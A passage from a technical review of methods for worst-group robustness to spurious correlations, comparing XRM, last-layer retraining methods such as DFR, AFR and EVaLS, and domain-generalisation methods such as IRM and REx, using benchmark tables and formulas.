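Pezeshki and colleagues designed cross-risk minimisation (XRM) to provide such a rule. It replaces the single first model with two "twin" networks and produces guessed group labels for both the training and validation data.

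1. **Split the data.** XRM assigns each training example at random to one of two halves, and each twin trains on one half. For every example, there is then a twin that has not trained on it and cannot have memorised it.
2. **Train and flip labels.** At each step, each twin learns from the current labels of its own half, with equal weight for each class. XRM then looks at the other twin's prediction for each example. If that twin gives its favourite class a probability $p$, XRM replaces the example's label with that class with probability

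$$P(\text{replace}) = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

3. **Choose the twins.** Pezeshki and colleagues run XRM with ten random combinations of settings. They keep the one for which the largest share of labels differs from the originals at the end of training.
4. **Apply the cross-mistake rule.** An example goes into the "mistake" environment if either twin misclassifies it, judged by its original label, and into the other environment if both are right. Combining the environment with the class gives two groups per class.
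5. **Train the final model.** Any method that needs group labels can use these groups for training, and can use worst-group accuracy over the guessed validation groups for tuning.

With two classes, the replacement probability is $2p - 1$. Suppose a twin that has not trained on an image of a waterbird on land gives "landbird" a probability of $p = 0.9$. XRM then changes the label to "landbird" with probability 0.8, and the image becomes one more example of a landbird on land. The other twin, which does train on this image, now has one fewer exception to learn from and relies more on the background, so its own predictions cause more flips. If $p = 0.5$, the label stays the same. This protects the labels early in training, when mistakes are still random.

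Ordinary training (ERM) would expose the groups less clearly. It classifies about 60% of the worst group in Waterbirds correctly, so its mistakes on new images would include less than half of that group. Label flipping pushes the twins towards misclassifying the whole minority. On Waterbirds, the flips fell almost entirely on the two minority groups and levelled off during training, so there is no need to stop at a particular moment. Pezeshki and colleagues found XRM needs both the split data and the flipping to work well.

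### How well XRM's groups work

The main comparison trained Group DRO with three sources of groups and reported accuracy on the worst human-labelled group:

| Dataset | Classes as groups | Human group labels | XRM's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Average | 67.7% | 80.5% | 80.4% |

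Pezeshki and colleagues report averages of 80.4% for XRM and 80.6% for human labels, but their individual figures for human labels average 80.5%. Either way, XRM matches the human labels without using any for training or tuning.

On Coloured MNIST, XRM's groups gave 69.7% and the human labels 10.1%. The human labels in this version record which of two environments an image came from, and colour matches the class for 80% of images in one environment and 90% in the other. A model that follows colour does well in both, so worst-group accuracy over these environments cannot reveal its reliance on colour. XRM separates out the digits whose colour is unusual for their class.

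How closely XRM's groups match human labels depends on the second stage. With reweighting in place of Group DRO, the average over the same four datasets was 76.4% for XRM's groups and 78.7% for human labels. With subsampling, the averages were 68.9% and 73.6%, and on CivilComments alone XRM's groups gave 44.6% and human labels 71.1%. Idrissi and colleagues had found subsampling about as good as Group DRO on three of these datasets when the groups were correct, so the choice of second stage seems to matter more when the groups are guessed.

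XRM's lead over other label-free methods is also smaller than the paper's discussion suggests. Pezeshki and colleagues name JTT, at 58.9%, as the second-best method without group labels, but their results table lists BAM, which deliberately amplifies a first model's bias, at 79.8%. BAM beat XRM on Waterbirds (89.1% to 88.1%) and CivilComments (79.3% to 72.2%).

Counting flips is a flawed selection rule because it rewards mistakes of any kind. A twin that assigned every example to one class would cause many flips, so Pezeshki and colleagues discard runs in which the twins misclassify an entire class. Mislabelled examples are harder to screen out. CrossSplit, an earlier method with almost the same construction, treats a confident mistake on an example outside a network's own half of the data as a sign that the label is wrong. XRM treats the same mistake as a sign of a minority group, so in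 noisy data its "mistake" environment would contain both mislabelled and minority-group examples.

### What model selection costs

Tuning also takes a lot of computation. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained over 5,000 models to compare eight methods with ERM on five image datasets. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, then reran the best three with three random seeds. Even among carefully chosen settings, a poor choice could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70%.

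This tuning used group labels on the validation data, and it helped ERM too. ERM scored 80.1% on Waterbirds and 78.7% on CelebA, compared with 83.1% and 81.5% for JTT. JTT's advantage was about three points on each dataset, far below the 14 and 34 points that Liu and colleagues reported. Validation labels may therefore account for a good part of the improvement that papers credit to the second stage.

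Two-stage methods take especially large amounts of computing to tune because researchers usually judge a first model by training a final model on the groups it infers. With ten settings for each stage, trying every combination means training 100 final models. Joshi and colleagues estimate that scoring the inferred groups directly would reduce the computing needed for tuning by a factor of about 100. Scoring them for accuracy would still require some true group labels.

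XRM's flip count ranks the first-stage settings before any final model is trained. An XRM run takes about as long as one ERM run. On Waterbirds, it took 10 minutes, compared with 20 hours for Learning to Split, which searches for the division of the data on which a model generalises worst.

### Choosing a model after refitting its last layer

A final model's worst-group accuracy can also be misleading if the team plans to refit its last layer. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose refitting before choosing a model. They save several versions of a network during training, freeze the features of each and fit a new linear classifier to the validation data, weighting each group equally. They then deploy the combination of features and classifier with the highest worst-group accuracy on that data.

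The features come from a first stage without group labels. After a short period of ERM, ProME averages the features of each class into a prototype. It scores each example by how much closer it is to its own class's prototype than to the other's, and splits the training data at the median score. Further training then penalises differences between the two halves. Wang and colleagues compared four variants of this stage on Waterbirds:

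| First stage | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ProME | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss instead of prototypes | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| No penalty on differences | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Split from a separate, frozen network | 69.0% | 90.6% |

The variants differ by 12.2 points before refitting but by only 1.25 afterwards, which is within the variation between runs. The earlier scores would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing which model to deploy. The elaborate first stage also contributed little to the final result on this dataset. On CelebA, refitting a single saved version gave 86.9%, while choosing among several gave 89.3%, or 89.9% when the candidates were picked at random.

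This rule still needs group labels. It uses the same labelled data to fit the new classifiers and to rank them. A ResNet-50 represents each image with 2,048 numbers, while Waterbirds has only 1,199 validation images, so weakly penalised classifiers could all fit those images perfectly, and the ranking could not tell them apart. ProME chooses the penalty by cross-validation, which should limit this problem, but ranking the classifiers on separate data would be a stronger test.

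Wang and colleagues sort published results by how much group information each method used. The averages here cover Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments:

| Use of human group labels | Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 59.1% |
| None | XRM with Group DRO | 83.1% |
| Validation, for tuning | JTT | 79.0% |
| Validation, for fitting and tuning | DFR | 83.8% |
| Validation, for fitting and tuning | ProME | 87.0% |
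| Training and validation | Group DRO | 83.4% |

These scores come from different papers that tuned their methods differently, so gaps of about a point mean little. Much of ProME's lead comes from CivilComments, where it scored 78.7%, against 72.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

### Dispensable labels or a new assumption

XRM's scores support the view that group labels are now dispensable. Without using any, it matched the results obtained with human group labels on four standard datasets, and it came within a point of DFR, which fits its classifier to group-labelled validation data. XRM was also not very sensitive to its settings. When Pezeshki and colleagues varied the learning rate and penalty on Waterbirds, the run with the most label flips led to a score of 87.3%, and quite different settings did almost as well.

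The opposing view is that XRM replaces the labels with an assumption. It chooses the twins with the most flips, which are those that rely most on whatever feature a network learns first, and treats that feature as spurious. Pezeshki and colleagues accept that every method needs an assumption of this kind, and XRM does worse than ERM on coloured digits when colour is the core feature. As with Lin and colleagues' side information, nobody can check the assumption without already knowing the core feature.

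The second view seems better supported. The evidence that flip counts track worst-group accuracy comes from Waterbirds, where human labels were available to measure it, and researchers chose Waterbirds and CelebA as benchmarks because ERM was known to fail on them. A team with new data doesn't know whether ERM will fail on it. If the team knows the spurious attribute, it can label about a hundred validation examples and tune on those, provided that enough of them come from the minority groups. If it doesn't, it can use XRM, which assumes that the model learns the spurious feature first.

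## Is it enough to retrain only the last layer?

Several of the best results so far came from freezing a network's features and refitting only its final linear classifier. The reasoning is that an ERM network already computes the core feature and makes mistakes because its last layer gives the spurious feature too much weight. If that is right, training a second network is unnecessary.

### Deep feature reweighting

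Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this idea by taking the background away. They trained a ResNet-50 by ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which different shares of the birds had the matching background. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Training images with matching background | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
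|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without any birds on the wrong background still recognised birds almost as well as the other two when the background was removed. All three networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so their bird features may have come from that earlier training.

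To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a more complex picture, but made the digit the spurious feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier fitted to the network's features identified the complex picture nearly as well as a network trained on those pictures alone. When the digit always matched the label, this still worked for pictures of other digits and clothing, and failed only for cars and trucks, the hardest pictures.

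Deep feature reweighting (DFR) turns this test into a method:

1. Train a network by ERM on the training set.
2. From the validation set, take every example of the smallest group and an equal number from each other group.
3. Discard the network's last layer and fit a new one to this balanced set $B$, keeping the features $\phi(x)$ fixed.
4. Repeat with ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

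The new layer, with weights $w$ and intercept $b$, minimises

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \ell\big(w^{\top}\phi(x)+b,\;y\big) + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

The penalty pushes the weights of unneeded features to zero, which matters because $B$ is small. On CelebA, $B$ has 4 × 182 = 728 images, while the training set has 162,770. DFR needs no group labels on the training data, but it uses the validation data's group labels to build $B$ and to choose $\lambda$.

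| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

DFR performs clearly worse than Group DRO only on MultiNLI. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer on held-out examples works significantly better than reusing the training data. A likely reason is that the network has already memorised the exceptions in the training data.

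### Balancing classes instead of groups

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested how much of DFR's gain depends on balanced groups. When they replaced three quarters of the worst-group examples in DFR's balanced set with other examples of the same class, retraining still achieved 67% of the full improvement over ERM, averaged over four datasets.

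They then dropped the group labels and balanced only the classes, using half of the validation set. They used the simplified version of CivilComments, so the CivilComments scores can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Last layer retrained on | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced data | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
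| Balanced groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes works as well as balancing the groups on Waterbirds and nearly as well on CivilComments, but much worse on the other two datasets. The Waterbirds result is again due in large part to the balanced validation set.

LaBonte and colleagues also reported a "free lunch". They trained a network with balanced classes on 95% of the data, then retrained its last layer on the remaining 5%. On three of the four datasets, this beat class-balanced ERM on all the data by up to 17 points, without using group labels even for tuning. Results on MultiNLI got worse, perhaps because ERM needed all the available data there.

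### Selecting examples by disagreement

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), from the same paper, tries to select a small held-out set that is richer in minority examples. The best version picks the held-out examples on which the predicted probabilities of the fully trained network and a copy saved early in training differ most. A person then provides class labels for these examples, and SELF finetunes the existing last layer on them with balanced classes.

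This version scored 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI. It needs class labels for less than 3% of the held-out examples, and sometimes for only 20 examples. It still uses group labels for tuning, although 1% of the usual number was enough.

Selecting examples by disagreement works better than selecting them by mistakes when the early network is less biased than the final one. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell as training went on, so the early network's mistakes identified minority-group examples poorly. Selecting by those mistakes gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 79.1% for disagreement.

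Selecting examples by disagreement may matter less than it appears from these scores. When LaBonte and colleagues picked the same number of examples at random, they got 91.1% on Waterbirds, 80.2% on CelebA, 80.5% on CivilComments and 65.0% on MultiNLI. Disagreement did much better than random selection only on MultiNLI, and the random results on CelebA varied too widely between runs to tell which method is better there.

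### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, keep all the held-out examples and weight them by how badly the first model predicts them. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training set and retrains the last layer on the other 20%. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of held-out example $i$, the example's weight is

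$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i)}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_j)}$$

Here $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, which balances the classes, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly poor predictions count. The new last layer $w$ minimises the weighted loss plus a penalty for moving away from the old layer $\hat w$:

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell_i(w) + \lambda\,\|w-\hat w\|_2^2$$

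At $\gamma = 4.4$, an image of a waterbird that the network gives a 0.05 probability of being a waterbird gets $e^{4.4 \times 0.9} \approx 52$ times as much weight as one it gives 0.95. Each of the four groups in Waterbirds then has between 15% and 31% of the total weight, whereas their shares of the training images range from 1.2% to 73%.

Unlike JTT, AFR doesn't have to stop training the first model early, because the network has not memorised the held-out examples. AFR took 6% longer than ERM on average, while JTT took about three times as long as ERM. AFR scored 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments, within a point of JTT or ahead of it on all four.

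AFR uses group-labelled validation data to tune $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ and decide when to stop training. On Waterbirds, five labelled examples were enough for nearly the full gain, while DFR fitted to the same five did worse than ERM. AFR probably needs so few labels because the tuning matters little on this dataset, where every $\gamma$ from 0 to 30 beat ERM.

On CelebA, retraining the last layer with truly group-balanced weights reached 86%. Qiu and colleagues then trained a neural network to find the most balanced weights it could from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but those weights still did not balance the groups. JTT has the same limitation, because blond women outnumber blond men by about 16 to one and dominate its error set too.

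### Balancing high and low losses

EVaLS (environment-based validation and loss-based sampling) uses no group labels. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) split the validation set in two and retrain the last layer on the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss examples in each class from one part. As in LfF, a high loss suggests that an example belongs to a minority group. Including the low-loss examples should keep the retrained layer from learning the reverse correlation.

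The paper proves that suitable cut-offs exist if the network's outputs for each group are normally distributed and either the minority's outputs are more spread out or the two groups are far enough apart. The proof allows a different cut-off at each end, but the method uses the same $k$ for both.

EVaLS uses the other part of the validation set to choose $k$ and the remaining settings. EIIL, described earlier, splits this part into two guessed environments. EVaLS then divides each environment by class, which gives four cells when there are two classes, and keeps the model whose worst-cell accuracy is highest. On datasets with spurious correlations, the minority group's share of a class differed between the two environments by 28.7 percentage points on average. For the rarer class in CivilComments it differed by only 0.8 points, so Ghaznavi and colleagues do not use the fully label-free version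 on CivilComments or MultiNLI.

| Method | Data for the last layer | Use of human group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Validation | Fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| SELF | Validation | Tuning | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| AFR | Training | Tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| EVaLS with labelled tuning | Validation | Tuning | 89.4% | 84.6% | 75.1% |
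| Class-balanced retraining | Validation | None | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| EVaLS | Validation | None | 88.4% | 85.3% | Not applied |

AFR's score on Waterbirds is more impressive than it looks in this table, because AFR is the only method here that does not retrain on the validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced.

EVaLS did best where the human labels were incomplete. On UrbanCars, which has two spurious attributes, it scored 82.1%, compared with 79.6% for DFR and 18.7% for ERM. Balancing the groups for a known attribute does not correct for an unknown one. Ghaznavi and colleagues accept Lin and colleagues' theorem and say they aim only to reduce a trained model's reliance on shortcuts, without identifying which features are spurious. If the model relied mainly on the core feature, the same procedure could reduce that reliance instead.

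### Where the improvement comes from

The "free lunch" was puzzling because the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge on the class average. Majority groups would dominate that average and bias the last layer, while the features of held-out examples would stay spread out and allow a fairer fit. But the researchers rejected this explanation because the features had not collapsed even after three times the usual amount of training.

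They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM models on the held-out examples. Retraining gave significant gains over ERM only when the held-out set had the better group balance, and it hurt performance when the balance was worse. As the ratios changed, the worst-group accuracies of ERM and the retrained models were correlated, with an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.74 on CelebA and about 0.80 on MultiNLI.

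Hill and colleagues found the same result on the standard datasets in their natural proportions. This time they took the held-out examples for Waterbirds from the training set, because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. On all four datasets, retraining without class balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's.

They conclude that the label-free methods work by balancing the groups implicitly. AFR does this through its weights, and class balancing does it because a minority group often belongs to a rare class. On CelebA, for example, class balancing raises the share of blond men from 0.9% of the data to 2.9%, still far from the 25% of a group-balanced set.

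This doesn't explain gains over an ERM model that was itself class-balanced, which Hill and colleagues attribute to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by drawing examples from rare classes more often, which can harm a network on CelebA and CivilComments as training goes on if all its layers are being trained. Refitting only a linear layer on fixed features avoids this harm and recovers roughly the score of a well-balanced ERM model, so the gains came mainly from poor training of the first model.

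The explanation is convincing but probably incomplete. In three combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments, retraining beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation. The way the last layer is fitted also matters, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) showed in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. The usual penalty on a linear classifier's weights favours directions in which the features vary most. If $v_j$ is the classifier's weight on direction $j$ after rescaling every direction to unit variance, and $\lambda_j$ is that direction's original variance, the penalty is

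$$\tau\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

High-variance directions are therefore easy for a classifier to use, and a large stretch of water is likely to produce one. Whitening rescales the features so that every $\lambda_j$ equals 1. On Waterbirds, it raised a linear classifier's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without using group labels or changing the mix of groups. It also improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds, but had no significant effect on either method on CelebA or MultiNLI. Whitening relies on the assumption that high-variance features are the spurious ones.

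### Whether ERM's features are good enough

All these methods can only reweight features that the network already has. In their benchmark, Yang and colleagues balanced the training of the features and of the classifier separately, and measured the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM:

| Main problem in the dataset | Balanced feature training | Balanced classifier training |
|---|---|---|
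| Spurious correlation | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |

Attribute imbalance means that some attribute is rare in training, whether or not it predicts a particular label. Rebalancing the classifier gave no improvement under this shift, and Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM's features are good enough only for certain kinds of shift. However, better feature training gave only a small gain. They class MultiNLI as attribute imbalance, yet DFR gained almost nine points there with true group labels, so the lack of improvement for the category as a whole doesn't rule out gains on individual datasets.

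Features can also be lost before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues' own experiments with ImageNet show a similar limit. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, their ResNet-50 classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

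Better features can come from more pretraining data. Yang and colleagues found consistent and significant gains in worst-group accuracy when they moved from the standard ImageNet to a larger version, and again with SWAG, a larger and more diverse source. Pretraining with labels mostly worked better than pretraining without them. Changing the architecture had mixed effects on images, and newer language models did not clearly improve on BERT, the text network used in most of these papers.

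### Vision-language models

Models such as CLIP learn from paired images and text, on a far larger scale than ImageNet, and can classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. They still perform poorly on some groups. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) found that, without further training, CLIP scored 51.3% on the worst group in Waterbirds and the newer SigLIP 2 scored 50.9%. In both models, the representation of a scene is close to the sum of separate representations of the object and the background (cosine similarity of about 0.8 for CLIP and 0.9 for SigLIP 2), so the background remains strongly present in the features.

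Last-layer retraining should suit such a structure because a linear classifier could ignore the background part, but the classifier needs some minority examples to learn which part to ignore. Zaazou and Thomas leave DFR and AFR out of their tests with a perfect correlation because earlier work had shown that they fail there. Instead, they paste each object onto many random backgrounds, average the resulting representations, and train the encoder to produce that average for the object on any background. A linear classifier on the new features exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds even with no minority examples in training or validation. Someone has to know that the background is the spurious attribute and cut out some objects, though 50 cutouts were nearly enough for peak performance.

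Other tests of CLIP are more favourable. *From What to How* (2025) found it more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and larger versions did better. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar categories cause errors that the CounterAnimal benchmark attributes to backgrounds. A low score on unusual backgrounds is therefore weaker evidence of a spurious correlation in natural photographs than in Waterbirds, where the researchers controlled the background.

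Guessed groups can also come from vision-language models. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses written descriptions of the spurious attribute to infer each image's group, then keeps CLIP's image features fixed and tunes only the text prompt with a reweighted loss. This resembles last-layer retraining, but someone must be able to describe the attribute beforehand.

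The language-model results in this section come mostly from BERT, which dates from 2018. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that class-balanced retraining could help with large language models, which are too expensive to train again, but they did not test it on one.

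## How is the problem related to domain generalisation?

Domain generalisation means training a model in some environments, such as a few hospitals, so that it works in others it has never seen. The field has its own benchmarks and vocabulary, but as in group robustness, the model should rely on core features and ignore spurious ones. The two problems differ in the range of test conditions the model has to handle and in how researchers divide up the data.

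### Two worst cases

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describe both problems with one formula. Each domain $d$ has a fixed distribution $P_d$, and the training and test data mix the domains in different proportions:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

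In group robustness, every domain in the test data also appears in the training data, and only the proportions change. In domain generalisation, the training and test domains do not overlap.

Group robustness therefore minimises the worst loss over all mixtures of the $m$ training groups. With $L_g(f)$ for the average loss of model $f$ on group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_f\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_g \ge 0,\ \ \sum_g q_g = 1$$

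No mixture can have a higher loss than the worst group, and a mixture containing only that group has the same loss, so the inner maximum is the worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues derive this from linear programming, where a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region. Group DRO therefore only has to track the $m$ group losses, even though there are infinitely many mixtures.

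For domain generalisation, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, take the maximum over the environments that are missing from training:

$$\min_f\ \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}} R^e(f), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{test}} = \mathcal{E} \setminus \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$$

Here $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, take the maximum over all environments, seen and unseen. Either way, nobody can compute it during training, because there are no data from the unseen environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, conclude that every method must assume something stays the same between the training and test environments. Benchmarks also tend to report average accuracy on the unseen domains, as Koh and colleagues point out, so published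 scores often don't measure the worst case.

Real tasks can combine the two problems. In one WILDS dataset, the task is to classify land use from satellite images. The test images come from the same regions as the training images but from later years, so the years are unseen domains. One model was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

### Groups and sources

Researchers define groups by label and spurious attribute, but the environments in domain generalisation are usually sources of data, such as the 323 wildlife cameras or five hospitals in WILDS. The spurious attribute can predict the correct label for most examples from every source, so a model that relies on it may do well on each source.

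The usual version of Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues created, is an example. They flip a quarter of the labels at random, so shape matches the label in only 75% of the images. Colour matches it in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Minimising the worst error over the two training environments therefore favours colour.

Mixtures explain what goes wrong. Let $A$ be the distribution of images whose colour agrees with the label, and $D$ the distribution of images whose colour disagrees. The two training environments are $P_1 = 0.8A + 0.2D$ and $P_2 = 0.9A + 0.1D$, and the test environment is $0.1A + 0.9D$. The test environment is a mixture of $A$ and $D$, but it is not a mixture of the two training environments, because writing it in terms of them takes a negative weight:

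$$P_{\text{test}} = 8P_1 - 7P_2$$

A guarantee for every mixture of $A$ and $D$ covers the test environment, unlike a guarantee for every mixture of the two sources. Dividing the data by whether colour agrees with the label thus turns this domain generalisation problem into a group robustness problem. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) similarly describes ZIN, a method by Lin and colleagues, as assuming that the training environments are all mixtures of a few fundamental ones.

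This works only because the test environment changes the strength of a correlation that already has exceptions in the training data. If a new hospital's scanner produces images unlike any in training, no mixture of training groups will match them. Most domain generalisation benchmarks are closer to the scanner case. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods on seven datasets, and Coloured MNIST was the only one in which the domain changed the relation between image and label. In the others, such as one that combines photographs with cartoons, the images look different from one domain to the next, but their relation to the label probably stays the same.

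### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses differences between environments to find the features to discard. It looks for features $\Phi$ from which the expected label is the same in every environment:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h,\, e] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h,\, e'] \quad \text{for all } e, e' \text{ and all } h \text{ that occur in both}$$

On Coloured MNIST, shape passes this test and colour fails it. A feature that is always zero may also pass, so the features must predict the label well too. The full problem is

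$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires a single classifier $w$ to be the best possible one in each environment. Checking this exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every step, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

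$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

Now $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. The gradient is zero if making the model slightly more or less confident would not lower its loss in that environment. Suppose a model uses only colour and makes every prediction with 85% confidence, which matches its accuracy on the pooled data. It is underconfident where colour is right 90% of the time and overconfident where colour is right 80% of the time. The gradients are −0.087 and +0.087, so they cancel in the pooled data, but each adds to the penalty. A model that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, has a zero gradient in both environments.

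Arjovsky and colleagues measured test-environment accuracies of 66.9% for IRM, 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for a model trained on greyscale images. They proved that IRM finds the invariant features in a linear setting, but the number of environments required grows with the number of features. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, although two environments were often enough in their experiments. Later work found that the penalty has several minima on some nonlinear data, and that some of these minima are not invariant.

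A linear example in the IRM paper shows the method's advantage over robust optimisation. $X_1$ causes $Y$, with some noise, and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $Y$. The two training environments have noise variances of 10 and 20. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments. The best coefficient for $X_2$ alone is 0.952 in one and 0.976 in the other, so $X_2$ fails the invariance test. Minimising the worst training loss gives a predictor that works for noise levels between the two, while IRM's predictor uses only $X_1$ and works for all noise levels.

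### Risk extrapolation and CORAL

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed risk extrapolation (REx) in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). They start from Group DRO over $m$ environments and allow negative weights down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_{e} \lambda_e R^e(f) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R^e(f) + \lambda_{\min}\sum_e R^e(f)$$

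Setting $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ gives ordinary Group DRO. The test environment in Coloured MNIST needs $\lambda_{\min} = -7$, by the formula for $P_{\text{test}}$ above. A more negative $\lambda_{\min}$ puts more weight on equalising the losses across environments. A simpler version, V-REx, minimises the sum of the losses plus a multiple of their variance. It scored 68.7% on the Coloured MNIST test environment, compared with 22.3% for Group DRO over the two training environments. REx does badly when some environments have noisier labels than others, because it can equalise the losses by making the model worse on the cleaner data.

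CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the features themselves across environments, without looking at the labels. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed their version for domain adaptation, where unlabelled examples from the test domain are available during training. They add this term to the classification loss:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S - C_T\|_F^2$$

$C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the network's $d$ features in the training and test domains, and the norm sums the squared differences between their entries. For domain generalisation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead match the means and covariances across the training domains. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL may miss more complex differences between distributions.

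Ignoring the labels is a bigger weakness for spurious correlations. The two colours are about equally common in both training environments of Coloured MNIST. A model that uses only colour therefore has nearly the same feature mean and covariance in each, and CORAL barely penalises it. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the features separately for each label could solve this task, but would fail if the mix of digits also changed between environments.

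None of these methods reliably beats ERM on domain generalisation benchmarks. On four of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's datasets, IRM and V-REx were within 1.3 points of ERM. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues still found no method that convincingly outperformed ERM. The kind of shift partly explains this. If environments differ only in how the images look, every model that fits the true relation between image and label already satisfies the invariance condition, so IRM has nothing to correct.

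That doesn't explain why IRM scored only 51.8% on Coloured MNIST in this comparison, against 52.0% for ERM. Both scores are averages over three runs, each with a different environment held out for testing. The likely cause is selecting models by their accuracy on the training environments, which favours models that rely on colour when the reversed environment is held out.

### How EIIL infers environments

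IRM, REx and Group DRO all require each example to be labelled with the environment it came from, but dataset makers often discard this information. MNIST's makers, for example, shuffled digits from different writers so that the training and test sets had similar mixes. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that such shuffling destroys the evidence of which features are stable.

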